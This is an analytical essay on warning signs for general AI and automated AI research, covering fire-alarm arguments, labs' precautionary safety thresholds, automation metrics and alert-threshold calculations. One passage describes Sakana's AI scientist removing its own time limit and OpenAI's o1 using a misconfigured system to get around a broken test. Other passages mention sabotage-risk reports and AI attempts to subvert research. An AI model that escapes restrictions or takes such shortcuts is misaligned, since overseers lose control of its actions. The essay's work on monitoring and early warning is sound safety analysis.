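The first of the four "canaries" proposed in Etzioni's article, AI that formulates its own learning problems, is a plausible sign but impossible to score. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana released an "AI scientist" that generated hypotheses about a computer program, tested them and wrote up the results, but experts called its papers trivial and poorly reasoned. Etzioni gave no test for deciding whether a system like this formulates its own learning problems.

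The others were human-level driving, AI doctors, and an assistant such as Alexa holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Chatbots have long since met the conversational standard. Etzioni was testing a consumer product in early 2020, months after research systems had passed 90% on Winograd schemas, so his warning sign seemed absent partly because he was watching the wrong system.

The scores also depend heavily on the window. If general AI arrives in 2033, three of the first four rows of the table will be false alarms, but only one would be with a twenty-year window. The rest would be correct warnings. These rows can't provide a false alarm rate with either window, because nobody kept a list of all the proposed signs and all the periods in which they did not appear.

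Yudkowsky offers a reason to expect false alarms from milestones in particular. People are unsure how much general ability each task needs, so the tasks that AI completes first will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most because they didn't foresee a shortcut. Even if the difficulty estimates for ten milestones are reasonable on average, the first few that AI reaches could all be false alarms.

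How a system passes a milestone matters, so people should write down beforehand what kind of success would count. A pass by a system built only for that test is weak evidence, much weaker than a pass by a general system with no special preparation.

Without a written standard, it is hard to tell learning from making excuses. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025), Deni Ellis Béchard describes people raising the standard for intelligence each time AI meets it, and notes that GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test barely made the news. Scott Alexander is more ambivalent in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (September 2024). He writes that each advance alone tends to look like a trick, but that dismissing all of them looks like moving the goalposts.

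Alexander extends the point to signs of danger. Around 2010, an AI editing its own code to escape a restriction, or breaking out of its test environment, would have seemed an obvious alarm. By 2024 both had happened, in a way. Sakana's system removed its own time limit, but it did so after its coding tool showed a model an error message saying that time had run out and asked for a fix. OpenAI's o1 got around a broken test by using a misconfigured part of the computer to reach a file it had been told to find. Neither led to a catastrophe within two years, so both were false alarms as warnings of catastrophic loss of control in that period. But they were quite good warnings that agents would take drastic shortcuts, as the agent at Amazon Web Services did in December 2025.

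### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about why people might fail to act even on good evidence. He starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wanted to look panicky, and each person took the others' calm as a sign of safety.

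He argues that a fire alarm works by solving this social problem. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He claims that general AI will have no equivalent. There may be plenty of warning signs, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean.

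He uses historical examples to show that even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. When a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, and almost everyone else knows less. Researchers also judge how far away a technology is by how hard the work feels with today's tools, and frontier work always feels hard.

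Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The deadline seems to have fallen around late 2018, and a system reached 90.1% in 2019, so that panellist was probably narrowly right.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the account of fire alarms in her 2021 reply. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks real alarms work because they wake people, because they make an unbearable noise, and because in schools and dormitories an authority insists that everyone leave.

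Grace argues that societies usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. She cites the ozone hole, where a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several national bans on the chemicals responsible, after smaller groups had been worried for some time. She accepts that fear of looking foolish slows people down, but denies that it paralyses them until a single decisive event.

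A reader's comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, defends Yudkowsky. The reader accepts that alarms may well be rare for most risks, but considers this bad news because it means nobody has paid to build a way of creating common knowledge.

Since 2017, opinion has moved more as Grace describes. AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, without any single event that everyone accepted as proof. Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as before until very near the end. His narrower claim, that no sign would win general agreement, has held up so far.

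His argument also combines two problems that need different solutions. One is weak evidence, but acting is often still justified under the cost rule, since a 15% chance can be enough. The other is that nobody wants to move first. Better evidence may not help much with that, but an agreed plan could. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drilled them in childhood. Grace notes that people built fire alarms, and that a cautious policy is easier to write long before an emergency, when it doesn't make its author look frightened. A government could likewise choose an alert threshold in advance, even an imperfect one, and rehearse what happens when an indicator crosses it.

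### Safeguards adopted without proof of danger

AI laboratories have already built something similar for weapons and hacking risks. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This shifts the burden of proof, because uncertainty alone can trigger the safeguards.

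In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

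OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In April, it had judged that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High level in any category of dangerous capability. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to take precautions. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

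The approach spread to cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI had judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be below the High level, but expected its models to cross it soon. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that the company again lacked definitive evidence but could not rule the capability out. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but none as High in AI self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

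In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research and development. But it wrote in the update log of its Responsible Scaling Policy that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

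The companies deliberately accepted the risk of false alarms in these decisions, and the cost rule mostly supports that choice. The harm they are guarding against is enormous, while the burden of responding is fairly small. It consists of some extra computing, some legitimate questions that the filters wrongly block, and the expense of better security. Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

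It is much harder to say how many of these alarms were false. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two of the GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets unaided. That result helped show that the two models were below "Critical", the company's highest level, but it does not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the lower "High" level. For biology, a fair test would compare how novices perform with and without a model that has no safeguards. The absence of an attack is weak evidence that an alarm was false, because effective safeguards would also prevent one.

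An alarm based on "cannot rule out" also soon stops being informative. Once OpenAI treats every new flagship model as High in biology, the rating no longer distinguishes one model from the next. The rule still keeps safeguards in place, but outsiders who want to know whether the danger is growing need another indicator, such as measured success on the steps of an attack.

### What false alarms cost in credibility

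A signal that works as designed can still appear broken. If its predictive value is 15.5% and its alarms are treated as independent, there is a 43% chance that the first five are all false. By then, people who expected a reliable warning would probably be ignoring it.

The evidence that people stop listening to fire alarms is mostly anecdotal. Grace collected posts from people ignoring alarms at an airport, a hospital and a subway station, one of whom expected to be at home ignoring the alarm when a real fire came. She left an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in a short time that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned. But people who calmly leave a building have little reason to post about it, so these stories don't show how quickly trust declines. They also don't show whether people would react the same way to a rare public warning about AI.

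The cost rule can still account for credibility. Suppose acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, as before, but each false alarm also does damage worth K by making people less likely to respond next time. With a predictive value of 15.5%, acting on the alarm remains worthwhile as long as K is below about 2.5, or two and a half times the cost of the response. A loss of trust that large is quite possible for a national emergency declaration, but unlikely for a closer inspection that few people outside the laboratory would notice.

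This is one reason to prefer responses that ask little of the public. A laboratory that turns on unnecessary filters annoys some of its users, but a government that orders an unnecessary shutdown may not be able to order another. Whoever issues a public warning should also state in advance what share of alarms they expect to be false. If officials say that about five alarms in six will be false, the first few false alarms will fit that estimate, but 20 in a row would be good evidence that the signal is worse than they thought.

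## Checking whether a signal comes early enough to use

A signal that is seldom false can still arrive too late for anyone to respond. Usable warning is the part of the lead time that remains after all the delays between the signal's first appearance and a completed response:

usable warning = lead time − (time to measure + time to analyse + time to decide + time to carry out the response)

The time needed to measure a signal includes the wait for the next test or published figure. Suppose AI systems begin to propose more than half of a laboratory's experiments nine months, or 39 weeks, before they take over its research. The laboratory's managers might notice within a week, spend two weeks checking the figures and one week deciding what to do, and need eight weeks to set up stronger review of AI-written work. These delays total 12 weeks and leave 27 weeks of usable warning. A government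 that needs nine months to place inspectors would have no usable warning, even if it learned of the change on the first day.

The lead time is a guess, because nobody has observed the event, so a range is safer to use than an average. If the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 18 months, a nine-month response would finish too late in a quarter of cases. Someone planning around the 12-month average would expect the same response to finish three months early.

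### Capability tests and company data

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI research automation in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting indicators into three categories: broad abilities, benchmarks of AI research tasks, and data on how companies use AI.

Measures of broad abilities may give early warning because high levels of automation probably require those abilities. They include completing tasks that would take a person months, handling messy tasks whose goals are unclear or hard to score, and learning new facts and skills on the job. Benchmarks of AI research tasks may also give early warning, because a model must be able to do a job before a company can hand it over. Company data lag behind, including the size of the tasks that staff delegate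 to AI, how often people step in, and how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed. Toner and colleagues still want these data because they describe real work.

Early indicators are often less direct. Toner and colleagues flagged all three broad abilities and three kinds of company data as especially valuable to collect, but none of the benchmarks for AI research. Someone who collected only early indicators would miss some of the best evidence of what has changed.

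Whether a benchmark gives early warning also depends on who is reading it. Outsiders typically see an internal model's scores only when the model is released. If staff have already used the model for three months by then, outsiders see the scores after the laboratory's work has changed, even if the laboratory saw them before.

Analysis can also use up much of the lead time. At the workshop, both optimists, who expected rapid progress, and sceptics, who expected a plateau, could explain away evidence against their view. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics blame a lack of general intelligence, while optimists blame poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, optimists expect it to speed up the rest, while sceptics think the easy tasks went first. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an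 extreme acceleration in advance. A government that waits for the two camps to agree could easily spend nine months on that alone.

### The ladder of research tasks

Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Rung | Examples | Benchmarks they knew of in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Several |
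| 2. Experiments | Implementing an experiment, gathering data, analysing the results | A few |
| 3. Ideas | Proposing experiments, working out what the results imply | None |
| 4. Strategy | Setting directions and priorities, running whole research campaigns | None |

Full automation requires the top rungs, such as research strategy, but Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on them until shortly before it happens. This is partly because tests of these skills are hard to build. A realistic test of research strategy would need a laboratory's code, data sets and records of past experiments, but companies keep theirs private, and models may already have seen the public ones in training. The answers are also hard to score, since it can take months to find out whether a research direction is good. Company data can't replace these tests, because as long as people set the direction,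 there is almost no record of AI systems doing so.

The ability to choose good research ideas is easier to test one part at a time. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This task is much narrower than deciding what a laboratory should work on, but it does measure part of that ability.

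As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how fast AI climbs the lower rungs. Suppose AI systems meet a set standard for engineering in January of one year, for experiments the following January, and for ideas that July. At the second rung, an observer who expected each rung to take 12 months would forecast that AI would meet the standard for strategy two years later. If each gap is instead half as long as the one before, AI will meet it nine months after the second rung. By the third rung the acceleration is obvious, but only three months remain. A government that needs nine months to respond would have to start at the second rung, after seeing only one gap, and it might be wrong, because a bottleneck could also make the last gap very long.

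### Which automation metrics lead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and its effects. They describe two as leading indicators: AI scores on research tasks, and comparisons of AI with human and mixed teams. The classification of the other metrics below is based on what each one records.

| Metric | Leading or lagging for AI research automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
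| AI scores on research tasks | Leading | Ability comes before use |
| AI-only teams compared with human and mixed teams | Leading | Shows whether people still add anything |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Slightly leading | Permission usually comes before routine use |
| Staff surveys on AI use and speed-ups | Mostly lagging | Staff describe work they have already done |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Lagging, but close to the top rung | Records decisions already made |
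| Researchers' time; headcount; distribution of computing; computing's share of spending | Lagging | Organisations adjust after the work changes |
| Improvements in computing efficiency | Lagging | Research must succeed before efficiency improves |
| Tests of oversight; misalignment tests; defects in AI output; attempts by AI to subvert research | Neither | These concern oversight, not the extent of automation |

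Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that there may be much less time left to intervene by the time the figures look worrying.

Whether a signal leads or lags depends on the target event. If the event is loss of control, misalignment tests and failed attempts at subversion could both be leading indicators, because they may come before a successful attempt. Defects in AI output would often still lag, since some errors are found only long after publication.

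Some lagging metrics have an early component that is worth asking for separately. Staff surveys can include a question about how much people expect AI tools to speed up progress over the next six months. Companies plan large training runs months ahead and reserve the hardware in advance, so a plan to give internal agents far more computing power would come before the shift in use. An outside inspector with limited access should probably ask for plans and permissions before headcounts.

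The October 2026 paper *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticises the metrics as lagging proxies and asks what value of any of them would indicate excessive risk. The criticism about timing goes too far, because it treats performance on research evaluations as a lagging measure, although an evaluation can reveal an ability before anyone relies on it. The criticism about missing thresholds is much stronger. Without an agreed value, people start arguing about how much automation is too much only after they have the figure, so the decision takes longer.

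The paper's alternative is an audit that resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Because this consequence is settled in advance, deciding how to respond could take almost no time. But a failed audit shows that staff have already lost track of some of their research, so it is a late sign of automation, even if it might still be an early sign of a loss of control.

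Anthropic has published a figure that could be used to set an action point. According to the same paper, the company reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. An alert threshold of 50% for work that Claude leads would still be well above the reported level. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but that figure has almost no room left to rise.

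The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract risk behind it. That seems right, but it is a better argument for setting thresholds on several metrics than for setting none.

### How old the published figures are

OpenAI has released some of the most detailed recent data on this subject. Its post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers inputs such as agent use and researchers' time, the research process, and outputs such as code and experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human help.

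| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is part of running experiments, the second rung of CSET's ladder, while writing serving code is part of engineering, the first. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that the rungs overlap, and these figures are a good reason not to treat the ladder as a strict sequence. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. A company can record this spending daily, but it doesn't show whether the agents succeeded.

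Success on the shorter tasks can serve as a leading indicator for the longer ones. If success on the 2–4 hour tasks rose in a straight line, it passed 35% in early July, a little over three months before the 4–8 hour tasks reached the same rate. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two dates, and the next interval could be shorter.

OpenAI published October's figures 18 days after the month ended, which is fairly quick, but outsiders won't see a new change until the next post. The previous set came out on 6 September, 73 days earlier. If the posts keep that spacing, outsiders will learn of a change at the start of November at the end of January, about 13 weeks later, which uses up almost all of the three-month lead that the shorter tasks give. The government then needs another nine months, so inspectors arrive a full year after the change.

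Governments could shorten the wait by asking companies for data directly. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of a few metrics, including the distribution of computing and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. A monthly report with a two-week delay would cut the longest wait from 13 weeks to about six. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more say over what staff share. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of the informal sharing that already happens. Requiring companies to report a short list of metrics, while leaving room for informal sharing, might keep most of the benefit of both.

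### Why productivity figures lag

People worry about AI research automation largely because it could make AI progress much faster. But a jump in overall research productivity is likely to be a late sign of automation, because the slowest step limits the overall speed. Toner and colleagues illustrate this with Amdahl's law from computer science. Speeding up some parts of a system brings diminishing returns, because the other parts take as long as before. If AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast.

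| Share of work that AI does | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, while going from 95% to 99% makes it another five times faster. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that automating a last human task, such as choosing the research direction, could accelerate progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. The speed-ups in the table are upper limits. The real ones could be far smaller if computing power runs short, or if researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model.

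Averaging adds another delay. Suppose a laboratory's research speed doubles on 1 October. Its output for the calendar year rises by only 25%, and the figure comes out the following year. A reader would see a good year but miss that the pace had already doubled. Hiring and headcount would probably change even later.

Statements from the laboratories suggest that parts of the research process are changing before the whole. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), which shares its main title with the later post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set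 priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated.

*Comprehension Audits*, however, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2026 that AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation. Both accounts may be accurate, since Google was assessing its own research and Amodei was describing the whole field. If Amodei is right, overall speed is rising while automation is under way, as a lagging indicator would. Google's finding is reassuring about October 2026 but is weak evidence about the following year, because overall speed could look much the same shortly before the last bottleneck disappears.

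### Early warning evaluations at Google DeepMind

In May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical capability level, its safety threshold for severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2024). The latest version of the framework listed on its *The Frontier Safety Framework* page is 3.1, from April 2026.

In the 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, crossing an alert threshold means that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google then assesses how close the model is to that level, analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. Most plans consist of better security and tighter controls on how people can use the model. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google may simply adjust the threshold. It may also test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes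 too fast for the existing safety buffer.

The alert has worked as intended at least once. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by ConductAtlas, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Google therefore had at least one model release to strengthen its protections.

Tying the threshold to the next test is the right idea, but outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough. Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, but doesn't quantify the buffer or the interval between tests. It requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It also assesses some earlier versions "as appropriate", but doesn't specify how long researchers may use a model internally before the full assessment.

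The response may also take longer than it needs to if a company has to develop protections after the alert, because the development time counts as part of the response. Google says that it may choose specific protections only when a model reaches the level in question. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that the companies tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance.

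Google's two critical levels for AI research show how much lead time depends on how an event is worded. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Nobody can confirm that until it has happened, so an alert for this level has to use something that moves earlier, such as success rates on the separate parts of research. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A test could show this before any team hands over its work.

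### How far below the critical level to set the alert

Suppose a model's capability doubles every 105 days, 90 days pass between tests, and a response takes 60 days. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert threshold in one test. Nobody reacts until the next test, 90 days later, and the protections are ready 60 days after that. In those 150 days, capability grows by a factor of 2^(150 ÷ 105), or about 2.7. For the protections to be ready in time, the alert threshold can be no higher than 1 ÷ 2.7, or about 37%, of the critical level. In general:

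alert threshold = critical level ÷ 2^((days between tests + days to respond) ÷ doubling time)

This calculation works for time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work and can keep doubling, but not for benchmark scores, which can't double once they pass 50%. The table below uses a 40-hour time horizon as an example of a critical level.

| Doubling time | Days between tests | Days to respond | Alert threshold | In hours |
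|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 days | 90 | 60 | 37% | 15 |
| 60 days | 90 | 60 | 18% | 7 |
| 60 days | 30 | 60 | 35% | 14 |
| 60 days | 30 | 15 | 59% | 24 |

With a doubling time of 60 days, the alert threshold has to fall from 37% to less than half that. Testing every month instead of every three months brings it almost back to 37%, and preparing the response in advance raises it well above 37%. A laboratory can shorten its own delays even though it can't control how fast the whole field moves.

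Keeping the 37% threshold after progress has sped up is dangerous. With a doubling time of 60 days, a model that scores just below the threshold reaches the critical level in 86 days, four days before the next test. Google's rule of adjusting the buffer when progress accelerates helps only if somebody notices the acceleration in time, and tests 90 days apart are slow to reveal it. Assuming a shorter doubling time than the current estimate would be safer, but it would trigger an earlier alert. If the laboratory sets the threshold at 18% and the doubling time turns out to be 105 days, the model crosses the threshold about 260 days before the critical level, when 150 would have been enough. An early alert is easier to accept if the first response is only closer monitoring.

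The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models arrive in steps. If a new model is three times as capable as the last, capability could go from just below 37% to above 100% in a single release. Testing versions of a model during its development reduces the size of the steps. Google does some of this by checking for material changes in capability after a round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training.

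For a government that relies on OpenAI's posts, the delays add up to a year, as calculated above. With a doubling time of 105 days, its alert threshold would be 9% of the 40-hour critical level, or about 3.6 hours. OpenAI's agents were already close to that in October, when they completed 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If the critical level were 160 hours instead, the threshold would be about 14 hours. But a government that takes the 40-hour level seriously and has no faster source of data should be recruiting its inspectors now.

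## Ruling out other causes of a change

An indicator can cross its alert threshold in good time and still be responding to something other than the target event. Developers may have changed how they train models, more people may be posting about AI failures, or employers may have stopped hiring because borrowing became expensive. The simplest causal diagram has two arrows:

```
approaching target event  →  indicator  ←  confounder
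```

Someone who sees only the indicator can't tell what caused it to change, so confounders add false alarms. The signal in the earlier example had a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, with a base rate of 2% a year. If a confounder that occurs in 30% of years also sets off the signal, the false alarm rate rises to 37% and the predictive value falls from 15.5% to about 5%. A check that exposes the confounder four times out of five, but wrongly dismisses one in ten of the other alarms, would raise the predictive value to about 10%.

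Four checks are useful for almost any indicator.

| Check | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Did the indicator grow faster than the activity that produces it? | AI incidents per million agent tasks |
| Comparison indicator | Did something move that the confounder affects but the target event does not? | Complaints about ordinary software on the same website |
| Order of events | Did the suspected cause come before the change? | Release of the first reasoning models and the date when scores sped up |
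| Data collection | Did anyone change what they count, or how? | New search terms for incident reports |

### Why AI capabilities sped up

If AI were starting to speed up AI research, one would expect to see a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested for one on four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the six months after the data they were fitted to.

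Progress on three of the four metrics had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

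At least three things besides AI speeding up research could explain the change. Developers were making heavier use of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. They were also letting models use more computing power on each question. And if companies release models more often, records fall more often, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI accounted for the third explanation by drawing a line between each record and the next instead of counting releases, and its conclusions held. It could not separate the first two because both changes happened within the same few months.

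WeirdML V2 is the exception and a useful comparison indicator. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. If AI were speeding up research across the board, progress on WeirdML V2 should speed up too, whereas gains from practice on particular kinds of task should produce roughly the pattern Epoch AI found. The exception therefore favours the training explanation, but only slightly, because only about a year of data predates reasoning models and a real break could easily have gone undetected.

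The three metrics that did speed up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A benchmark with scores going back to 2023 in a field where answers are hard to check would add more evidence than a fourth mathematics index.

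None of the explanations fits the order of events neatly. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, and a smaller one in METR's time horizon to October. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI acceleration they are supposed to explain. Reinforcement learning may already have been improving models that did not reason at length. But the date of a break fitted to a small number of models can easily be off by several months, so it probably isn't precise enough to distinguish between causes that arrived so close together.

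The shape of the curve is also in dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. They also proposed a model in which basic abilities and reasoning improve at separate rates, so a burst of progress in one may not last. None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared levels off smoothly, so its comparison could not have favored an S-curve. Longer time horizons since then don't refute the S-curve either, because it keeps rising after its steepest point. Refuting it would take a sustained run of results above the predicted curve.

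### Whether higher spending bought the gains

A model can often complete a harder task if its user pays for more computing, which lets it reason for longer or make more attempts. Progress bought this way is limited, because at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* ("inference" is the running of a trained model) argues that such spending probably doesn't explain most of the recent progress on METR's tasks. A reader suggested checking this by seeing whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does.

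Suppose the time horizon rises from two hours to eight, and the cost of a task at that length rises from $10 to $40. The cost per hour of human work is still $5, so the models can do longer tasks without costing more per hour. If the cost had risen to $160, each hour would cost $20, and higher spending might explain a good part of the gain. Comparing only total costs would be misleading, because a longer task should cost more.

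The adjusted figure still doesn't show what the new model could do on the old budget. To find out, testers have to run both models at several levels of spending and compare the whole curves. A July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes* covers metrics that track how an agent's performance changes with expenditure. An alert threshold for time horizon should probably include a spending limit, because otherwise a laboratory could cross it by spending ten times as much on the test.

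### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts each one. A model that always gives the correct next token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and this model's perplexity would be 2.

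*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

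Seven is a rough figure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Even four would be a big change, but its cause is much less clear.

Part of the break could come from how the figures were compiled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens under the old system and a model's loss is 0.40 per token, for a total loss of 100. If the new system divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.50 per token. The change would hide real progress in the earlier period and make the later break look sharper, but it could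 not by itself produce a steep fall in 2026. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. METR's graph uses release dates instead of training dates, which could also distort the slope. If two models finish training eight months apart, but the second is released three months sooner after training than the first was, the improvement appears to take five months and the slope is 60% too steep.

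The most serious rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model released around March 2026, very close to the break, as the product of two years of research. The account also fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

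If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, towards something like the average for the whole period. That average is a little under 0.05 a year, from about three and a half years at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fall should continue at 0.156 a year or get steeper. Another year of data would help a lot in distinguishing the two explanations, although some decisions have to be made sooner.

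Better training data might matter more than either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio could be very different at OpenAI. But if the company recently added a lot of high-quality code to its training data, loss on its own code would be one of the first things to improve. Measuring the same models on a fixed set of recent novels or medical notes would show whether the improvement is general.

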